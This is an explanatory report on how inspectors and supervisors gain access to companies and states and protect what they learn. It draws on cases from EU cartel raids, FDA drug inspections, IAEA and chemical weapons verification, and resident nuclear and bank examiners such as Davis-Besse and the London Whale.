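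In 2006 European Commission inspectors sealed a room overnight at a Munich office of E.ON Energie, part of a large German energy group, and found the seal broken the next morning. The company denied that anyone had opened the door and suggested that vibrations or a cleaning product might have damaged the seal. The Commission fined it €38 million in 2008, and the EU courts upheld the fine. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had removed a document, which would have been very hard.

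Companies now keep much of the relevant evidence on phones, where sealing a room doesn't protect it. During a 2023 inspection at International Flavors & Fragrances, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The European Commission noticed, and the company admitted the deletion and helped recover the data. In 2024 the Commission fined it €15.9 million, or about 0.15% of its turnover, after halving the fine because the company had cooperated.

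Both fines were far below the limit. A company can be fined up to 10% of its turnover for running a cartel, so a company that holds damning evidence might still gain by destroying it. The Commission reduces this temptation by increasing the cartel fine for obstruction, but that only helps if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel. Regulation 1/2003 also lets the Commission fine only companies, not their staff, while an American employee who deletes files to obstruct an investigation risks prison.

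### Losing the market

These powers are of little use to the FDA at a factory in India or China. An American warrant has no force there, and a manager who never visits the United States has little reason to fear an American prosecutor. But the factory's drugs have to pass through US customs, where the FDA can block them if the factory refuses inspection.

In 2012 Congress expanded the definition of an "adulterated" drug, which normally means one that is contaminated or badly made. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug now also counts as adulterated if the owner of the factory that made or stored it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection", or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling an adulterated drug in the United States is illegal, and the government can turn one away at the border. The FDA therefore only has to show that the company unreasonably kept it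 from checking the drug, not that anything is wrong with it. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The SEC similarly treats accounts as unaudited if the auditor qualified its opinion because it couldn't examine everything it needed to.

A company that wants to hide something will rarely refuse entry outright. The FDA's guidance document *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) lists subtler methods that may break the rule against obstructing inspections. For example, managers might leave the inspector in a conference room without documents, or send the staff home and claim that the factory isn't producing anything. They might stop the production line for the whole visit, block photographs that the inspector needs, or refuse to let the inspector take samples. Ignoring the FDA's attempts to arrange a visit can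 also count as a refusal.

A company may be limiting an FDA inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that the inspector can't search or sort it. Blacking out information is acceptable only if the FDA had no right to see it.

The guidance also accepts reasonable excuses. A company can keep inspectors out of a sterile area until they put on the right clothing, and can take longer to hand over records that need translating or that workers are using on the production line. The guidance isn't binding, and companies and inspectors can disagree about what is reasonable. But a company that delays an inspection risks losing its American sales, which will usually matter more to its managers than a $1,000 fine.

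The rule has two weaknesses. It can't put pressure on a factory that doesn't sell to the United States, though the FDA has less reason to inspect one. More seriously, if a factory is one of the few sources of a drug that patients need, such as a cancer medicine, keeping its product off the US market could do more harm than accepting an incomplete inspection, and the company may know this. Section 704 requires the FDA to take shortages into account when it finds problems. If an inspector reports insanitary conditions at a factory whose drug has recently been on the shortage list, a copy of the report must go promptly to the agency's drug shortage experts.

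## How can inspectors check a site without learning its secrets?

American drug law protects companies partly by listing what an inspector may not see, such as prices and financial data. This works because an inspector rarely needs those things to judge a drug. At a uranium enrichment plant, the evidence inspectors need is often in the same room as the secrets. They have to check that nobody is making material for a bomb, but the design of the machines is valuable to competitors and could help another country build a bomb.

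Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors use managed access, rules that let them check a site while its owner protects secrets irrelevant to the inspection. They also use methods that reveal little about a plant beyond what they need to check.

### Counting nuclear material

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The stated objective of the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material. The agency's working figure for a significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs.

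The main method is bookkeeping. The state divides each plant into areas and records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. If an area starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, the books should show 520 kg. If the staff measure everything and find only 518 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". This doesn't necessarily mean that someone stole it, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA reports the missing amount for each area along with its margin of error. To check the state's figures, inspectors compare reports with records, make their own measurements, take duplicate samples and watch the staff calibrate the instruments.

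Between counts, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. The seal the European Commission put on E.ON's door worked the same way. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

The nuclear safeguards agreement protects secrets mainly by limiting where inspectors go. Under the text reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), routine inspectors can visit only "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on beforehand. The state can ask the agency to draw a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area without watching what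 happens inside. The state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back to reread them.

The agreement also limits how much inspectors can disturb a plant. They can't operate equipment, and the state may escort them. Routine inspections can't average more than 50 inspector-days per reactor each year.

These limits make it hard to find material that a state never declared. If the IAEA thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can seek a "special inspection" at other locations, but it has to consult the state and get its agreement. If the state won't agree, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can call on the state to act urgently. The board can also report the state to the UN Security Council if the agency can't verify that no material has gone into weapons.

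### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a nuclear centre that the IAEA had been visiting for years. The agency had no routine right to enter those buildings. Its board approved the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997 to close such gaps, according to an IAEA booklet. The protocol binds only the states that accept it.

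A state with a protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also declare some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as researching enrichment and making certain parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already there, the notice is usually two hours, or less in exceptional cases.

Outside nuclear sites, inspectors can visit other places the state has declared, such as a parts factory, and can take environmental samples at any location they choose. Many of these rights are weaker, because a state that says it can't provide access only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way, such as allowing samples next door. The agency must give its reasons in writing, and must normally let the state explain a discrepancy before asking for a visit. It can skip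 that step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

Environmental sampling usually means wiping dust off surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory then looks for microscopic particles of uranium and measures their isotopes, which show how enriched the uranium is. Inspectors can collect dust without studying the machines, so they can learn a lot about what happened at a plant while learning relatively little about how its equipment works.

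Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, to keep inspectors and the plant safe, or to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access. But the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The owner may therefore restrict how inspectors reach a conclusion, but may not impose what an auditor would call a scope limitation, a restriction that prevents them from reaching one.

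The IAEA also has a duty to keep what it learns confidential, but managed access reduces how much it learns in the first place.

### Dust at Kalaye Electric

In 2003 the IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had tested centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied having tested centrifuges with nuclear material. When the agency asked to visit the workshop and take samples, Iran at first declined. The IAEA (2003) reported in June that Iran considered such visits obligatory only under an Additional Protocol, which it didn't have.

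Iran let inspectors inside in March but didn't let them take samples until August, after the agency had asked again in July. The Arms Control Association reported that inspectors had noticed "considerable modification" to the building since March, which could make the samples less accurate.

The laboratory nonetheless found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and IAEA officials told Iran in September that these didn't match its declared inventory. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. It said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand imported parts, and the agency later found this plausible for most of them. Inspectors could prove from the dust that Iran's account was wrong, but couldn't tell from the dust alone who had enriched the uranium.

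The evidence in this case survived five months of delay and a renovation. It is hard to know how often such clean-ups succeed, because inspectors find no evidence when they do.

### A chemical weapons challenge inspection

Article 7 doesn't list ways of shielding a secret, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If a member state suspects another of cheating, it can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a challenge inspection, even at a site that the other state never declared. The request must identify the site, the rule that the state may have broken and the reasons for suspicion. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a timetable. For an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are these:

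| Hours after the team reaches the country | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team arrives at the agreed point of entry and explains its mandate |
| 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another |
| 36 | The state brings the team to the boundary, and the team starts monitoring the exits |
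| 108 | The state lets the team inside |

Inspectors work outside the boundary until the state admits them. The state can propose a different boundary, but the new one must contain the whole area in the request. This lets the state keep inspectors further from a building, but not exclude the building from the inspection. The two sides can keep negotiating for 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the state's boundary becomes final, but the state must give access to the area inside.

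While they wait, inspectors can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not inspect people or private cars leaving the site.

A state can therefore keep inspectors out for up to five days after it learns where they are going. For up to the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. That is long enough to remove documents or small containers, but dismantling a production line and cleaning up every trace of a chemical would be much harder. The rules are stricter for declared chemical plants, where the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing and planning discussion of at most three hours.

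Once inside, the inspectors negotiate what they may see. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches, such as American warrant rules. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it can limit access to part of a site to one inspector.

The state can also restrict the chemical analysis of samples. A full analysis might reveal a company's formula, so the state can insist that the test show only whether the sample contains chemicals on the Convention's lists, such as nerve agents, or the substances those chemicals break down into.

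An owner could abuse these protections to hide a weapon under a cover. The Convention therefore requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. The state might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It chooses how much to show, so these efforts may not resolve the suspicion. But the inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they got, and whether it was enough to do their job. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

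As far as is publicly known, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Governments have accused one another of violations without asking for one. The lack of requests may mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, or that governments fear the consequences of a formal accusation or doubt that inspectors would find anything. Some officials and analysts have worried that states will stop taking the threat seriously if nobody ever uses it. The detailed rules for shielding secrets remain untested in a real challenge inspection.

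### Choosing buildings at random

The Convention also allows "random selective access", in which the state lets inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter. The state can keep most of its buildings closed, but it can't be sure that the inspectors will miss the ones that matter.

Suppose that a site has 20 buildings, two of which contain evidence of a violation, and that inspectors pick six at random. They miss both if the two are among the 14 buildings they don't enter. The chance that the first suspicious building is among those 14 is 14/20. If it is, the chance that the second is among the remaining 13 is 13/19. The chance that the inspectors find at least one is therefore

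1 − (14 × 13) / (20 × 19) = 1 − 182/380 ≈ 52%.

The chance rises quickly if inspectors can enter more buildings, or if there is evidence in more of them:

| Buildings with evidence, out of 20 | Inspectors enter 6 | Inspectors enter 10 | Inspectors enter 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 52% | 76% | 92% |
| 4 | 79% | 96% | 99.7% |

The share of buildings that inspectors enter matters more than the number. On a larger site with 40 buildings, two of them suspicious, six visits give only a 28% chance of finding evidence. Inspectors would need 12 visits to bring the chance back to about 52%.

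These figures assume that inspectors will recognise the evidence if they enter the right building, and that nobody moves it after they announce their choice. Monitoring the exits helps only if the owner tries to take the evidence off the site. Inspectors may do better than chance, because the Convention lets them choose the buildings, and a tip or an unusual ventilation system could guide them. The method works best as a deterrent. A government that would face an international scandal might not accept a 52% risk of being caught, but a 48% chance of missing the evidence is too high for inspectors to declare a site clean.

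### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Disarmament inspectors may one day have to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a country dismantles it. They can't just look at the object under a cover, because the cover could hide a fake. Radiation measurements could distinguish a real warhead from a fake, but would also reveal details of the warhead's design.

An information barrier is a device that takes such a measurement, compares it with limits both sides have agreed on, and shows only a pass or a fail. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to Russian visitors, using a real weapon component in a closed container. The device checked, among other things, whether the object contained weapons-grade plutonium, without displaying the measurements. But both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner may fear that the device secretly stores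 data, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged it to show a pass.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check warheads in which the detectors never hold the secret in readable form. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors need one warhead that they already believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile, so that they can test whether another warhead is identical to it.

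The test sends neutrons through each warhead into an array of detectors. The counts would normally form an image of the design, so the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count. A detector that should count 300 neutrons from a genuine warhead starts at 700, and one that should count 450 starts at 550. A genuine warhead brings both to 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform result, apart from random variation. A different object leaves some totals too high or too low. The owner could choose starting counts that would make a fake pass, but the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead, so a mismatch with a genuine warhead would probably reveal the cheating.

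In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes. They could tell whether two arrangements matched without revealing the pattern. The experiment didn't use real warheads, and it didn't solve the problem of finding a genuine warhead to compare others with. No treaty has yet relied on this method or on information barriers to confirm that a warhead is real.

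### Iran since June 2025

Managed access is of little use if a state won't let inspectors in at all. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended the IAEA's wider access there. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its basic safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

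The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the attacks. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. In June 2026 the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding more information. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited each undamaged site at least once since the attacks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped.

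The IAEA returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the agency's head said that month that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal. In September, the European Union told the agency's board that inspectors had been unable to inspect anything in the latest reporting period (statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service). In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was again the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. They still hadn't entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

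The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect and punishes the victim of the attacks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had told the agency in February that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations".

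Inspectors may be able to enter Iran's nuclear sites safely, and Iran may still have reason to fear that their reports could help somebody plan another attack. Iran hasn't told the International Atomic Energy Agency exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant is, as four Western governments complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). A cover can hide the design of a centrifuge, but inspectors can't verify a uranium stockpile without knowing where it is.

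## What does a permanent presence inside the company add?

A resident inspector is a government inspector stationed permanently at one site or company. American nuclear plants have them, and teams of examiners do a similar job at the largest American banks. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, visit a plant, leave, and rely on seals and cameras until they come back. Residents see ordinary working days as well as the days a company has prepared for. They also get to know the site well, which helps them notice anything odd but may make them too sympathetic to the people they see every day.

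### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspector programme predates the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where part of a reactor core melted, though it is often thought to have been a response to it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a trial began in 1974, and the NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors the next year. The accident at first slowed the programme, because the agency needed staff to deal with it. In September 1979 the NRC had 40 inspectors on site, against a target of 49. But the accident also made the programme more urgent, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

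Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it found. Employees can bring safety concerns to them. The inspectors sometimes come in at night or on weekends, and they give the agency its first assessment if something goes wrong.

Their access rests on a federal regulation, the NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections*. A plant must open its records, premises and activities to inspectors, and give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. The regulation suggests 250 square feet of office space for a site with one reactor. Once resident inspectors pass the usual identity, security and radiation checks, the plant must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Nobody at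 the plant may announce that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC also tries to keep residents from getting too close to the plant's staff. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships. In 2022, residents could stay at one plant for up to seven years. They could then move to another plant, since the NRC (2013) set no limit on the number of postings.

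### Fewer inspection hours

The residents are staying, but the NRC is inspecting less. In July 2025 it told inspectors to check the minimum number of items in each area instead of the usual average. In February 2026 its staff proposed much larger cuts to the baseline programme, the set of inspections that every plant gets. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, gives these figures for a typical site:

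| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, event follow-up and performance data | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The total falls by 38%. Residents would also take over some work from visiting specialists.

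King mainly argues that the plants have become safer. Between 2000 and 2024, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as common as in the programme's first five years. These are good signs, but they don't show how much inspection the plants need, because inspectors may be part of the reason for the improvement. King credits better equipment and maintenance, among other things, and concedes that the trends can't show exactly how many hours of inspection are enough.

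The paper provides some evidence that daily presence is useful. Over ten years, inspectors checking how plants identify and fix their own problems made 972 findings, of which 12 ranked above the lowest level of seriousness. All 12 came from residents and regional inspectors doing routine work or following up particular issues, and none came from the large team that visited every two years. But residents are there far more often than the team, so they have more chances to find things. King also warns that without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden defects.

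The commissioners approved the plan with changes on 25 March 2026. They kept the team that King wanted to drop, but it will be smaller and visit every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They cut engineering inspections more than King proposed, with a 175-hour inspection every three years instead of every year. That averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280.

They also changed which problems appear in public inspection reports. Broadly, a problem is now included only if it had some actual impact, such as putting a safety system out of action, though the plant must still correct smaller ones. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that this makes inspectors' judgements more consistent without weakening oversight. But King's paper records a formal dissent over the new threshold, and its sign-off sheet marks the Midwestern region as not concurring.

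The staff plan to review the results by December 2028. A September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of the changes it was making.

### Examiners inside banks

Several agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises their parent companies and some state banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code gives the OCC broad powers, including the power to question people under oath, and section 1820 gives the FDIC's examiners similar powers. Section 1820 also generally requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank each year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition.

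Supervisors examine the largest banks continuously. When Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the New York Fed described this work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of roughly 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reading the banks' internal reports, some of which arrived daily. They also met managers at every level, from the board to individual business lines, and could ask how someone had become comfortable with a risky decision. Occasionally they examined one subject in depth.

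Resident inspectors at nuclear plants can look at equipment, such as a pump, for themselves. A bank's risks are mostly in its records and computer models, so bank examiners depend more on material that the bank has prepared. Being in the building helps examiners know whom to ask, but is otherwise less useful than it is at a nuclear plant. British supervisors generally don't station staff permanently at banks.

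If examiners find a problem, they usually start in private and become more forceful if the bank doesn't fix it:

| Step | What it involves | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | Examiners tell the bank to fix a problem, often by a deadline | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may find it harder to expand or merge | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank's board agrees to a plan | Usually not |
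| Formal agreement or order | The agency can enforce it in law | Usually |
| Fine or ban | The bank or its executives pay, or executives lose the right to work in banking | Usually |

Bank supervisors can skip steps in an emergency. Some steps are private partly because news that a bank is in trouble can start a run on it. What examiners learn and write is confidential supervisory information, which neither the bank nor its supervisor may freely disclose. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether examiners missed an unfixed problem or saw it and didn't insist on a fix.

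### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

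The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant, and they had seen some of its effects. Rust and boric acid were clogging air filters inside the reactor building, and by late 2001 staff were changing the filters every other day, when they normally lasted about a month. The NRC's inspector general later found that an inspector had also seen the plant's 2000 report of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspectors didn't realise what these signs meant. The GAO found that they knew too little about how quickly boric acid could damage steel.

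Inspectors had the access they needed, so this was largely a failure to understand the evidence. More time at the plant might not have helped them, but a visiting corrosion specialist might have.

The NRC also failed to act. In 2001, after finding cracked nozzles at other plants, it asked operators about theirs. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year for an inspection. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until a planned refuelling stop at the end of March 2002, and the two sides agreed on a 16 February shutdown. The inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman rejected this and said the agency had decided on safety grounds.

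The company had given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency. The officials who agreed to the delay therefore relied on bad evidence, even though the agency had people on site who could have checked the plant's records.

Davis-Besse is also a reason to worry about the NRC's new reporting threshold. The clogged filters and rusty deposits there were warning signs of a danger that nobody had yet measured. Inspectors may now leave such signs out of their public reports if they can't show an actual impact on safety equipment, so an outside expert who might have recognised the pattern would not see them.

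### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. A London trader nicknamed "the Whale" for the size of his positions placed the trades for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which was supposed to invest its spare deposits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners assigned to the bank at the time.

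*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a Senate subcommittee's report from March 2013, found that the bank had never properly told the OCC about the portfolio, which tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In the same months the bank left details of the office's performance out of its regular reports to the OCC, and some reports didn't arrive at all. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the bank gave examiners reassuring answers that understated the problem. On another occasion, according to an OCC official, chief executive Jamie Dimon withheld the daily profit figures of a different division, the investment bank, from the OCC for about two weeks.

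But the examiners had also received useful information and not used it. The bank's reports showed that the office had repeatedly broken its own risk limits and had adopted a new risk model that cut its estimated risk by about half overnight. The OCC didn't ask about the breaches or the new model at the time, and didn't notice that other reports were missing. In 2010 its examiners had told the office to document its investment decisions better, but they hadn't checked whether it did.

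JPMorgan admitted mistakes but said its senior managers had acted in good faith and had not meant to mislead anyone. In September 2013 it paid about $920 million to American and British regulators.

The examiners mostly missed the trades, partly because the bank withheld information and partly because they didn't read what they had. Their legal right to see everything didn't help with a portfolio they didn't know about. The British directors' statement to auditors is meant to solve this problem.

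### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit. After it announced a loss on a bond sale, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

The Federal Reserve had seen many of the bank's weaknesses, according to a review published in April 2023 by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 examiners had criticised its plans for coping with withdrawals, and in 2022 they criticised its board and risk management. They lowered its rating that summer and started work on a memorandum of understanding, but still hadn't issued it when the bank collapsed more than six months later.

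Examiners were slower to recognise the danger from interest rates. They noted weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020 and 2021, but made no formal finding about it until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. They had also rated its management satisfactory for years. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

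Barr blamed this partly on weaker rules for banks of that size, and on pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting. Critics in the banking industry and Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, thought instead that examiners had spent too much effort on governance and paperwork and too little on interest rates and deposits. The record gives some support to both views, because examiners missed how urgent the main financial risk was and also let known problems wait.

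Bowman succeeded Barr in June 2025, and her view has shaped supervision since. That autumn the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and documents. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026. In October, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would mostly reserve formal findings for breaches of law and practices likely to cause material financial harm. During 2025 all three agencies also stopped examining banks for "reputational risk", the danger of bad publicity.

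The proposed banking rule resembles the NRC's new threshold, since both make it harder to record a problem that hasn't yet done much damage. With fewer minor findings to follow up, examiners could press harder on the important ones. That might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where managers had to divide their attention among 31 findings. But examiners would also have to show that a weakness was likely to be costly before formally objecting to it, and Barr complained that they already waited too long for proof.

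### Does more supervision make banks safer?

Disasters are a poor guide to how well supervision works, because nobody investigates a bank that stayed out of trouble after an examiner's warning. Comparing closely watched banks with others is also misleading, because supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and each district's supervisors spend more hours on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank may therefore get much more attention in a district with few large banks than a similar bank gets elsewhere. The study matched banks that ranked near the top of their districts by size with similar banks that didn't. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and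 suffered less in downturns, but didn't grow more slowly or make lower profits.

This is good evidence that more supervisory attention reduces risk at little cost to the bank. But the authors worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer, and matched banks can still differ in ways the data don't show. The study also measured attention rather than residence, so the same number of hours from visiting examiners might work equally well.

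Who the supervisors are also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares how state and federal examiners judged the same banks under the same rules, using the fact that many state-chartered banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. Banks were more likely to fail where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones.

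The study found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them. The difference between agencies seemed to come from how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, from its resources. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether long-term contact with a bank makes an examiner lenient, but they do show that agencies with identical powers can supervise quite differently.

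### Getting too close

Most of the evidence on how closeness to a company affects inspectors is testimony. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with about two dozen people, mostly the Fed's own staff. They described an organisation where people were afraid to speak up and softened their conclusions until everyone agreed. Some thought that examiners stationed at banks deferred too much to the banks. One said they had seen this begin within their first three weeks on the job.

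Interviews like these can show that insiders saw a problem, but not how common it was or how much it contributed to the crisis. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011 and put more senior people in charge of its bank teams. The argument resumed in 2014, when Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs, released recordings she had secretly made of her colleagues. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true. Dudley defended his staff before the Senate that November and pointed out that the big banks now held much more capital.

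After the London Whale losses, the OCC asked outsiders to review its methods. Jonathan Fiechter, a former American bank regulator, led the review, and supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore took part. Their December 2013 report recommended that the OCC reconsider keeping examiners full time in banks' offices. The reviewers worried that resident examiners could lose their objectivity, and that people who see only one bank have little to compare it with. Australia, Canada and Singapore supervised large banks mostly from outside.

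The OCC kept examiners at the largest banks but promised to rotate staff more systematically and to give more influence to specialists who compare several banks. The examiner in charge of a large bank was already supposed to move on after five years. Section 1820 also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised for a year after they leave the government. But examiners who rotate out take years of knowledge with them, and their successors have to learn how the bank works, partly from the bank's own staff.

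## What may inspectors reveal about what they have seen?

Inspectors learn things that a company's competitors would pay for, such as how it makes a drug or which of its loans are going bad. Managed access keeps some secrets from arms inspectors, but drug inspectors and bank examiners usually can't do their jobs without seeing a company's secrets. Companies hand these over partly because they have no choice. They also have some assurance that the secrets won't spread, because an official who leaks them can go to prison.

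### Officials' duty of secrecy

The general American rule is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn at work unless another law allows it. The Act covers trade secrets and information such as a company's profits, losses and ways of working. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must lose their jobs. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property* says prosecutors must prove that a federal employee disclosed confidential information. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the employee must also have known it was confidential.

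A second rule, section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, applies to drug inspections. It forbids anyone to reveal a secret manufacturing method learned in an inspection, or to use it for their own benefit. Inspectors can discuss the method with colleagues in the health department, or in court if it is relevant to a case under the drug law. A first offence carries up to a year in prison or a $1,000 fine, according to a 2009 text of the law published by TRAC, which compiles data on federal law enforcement.

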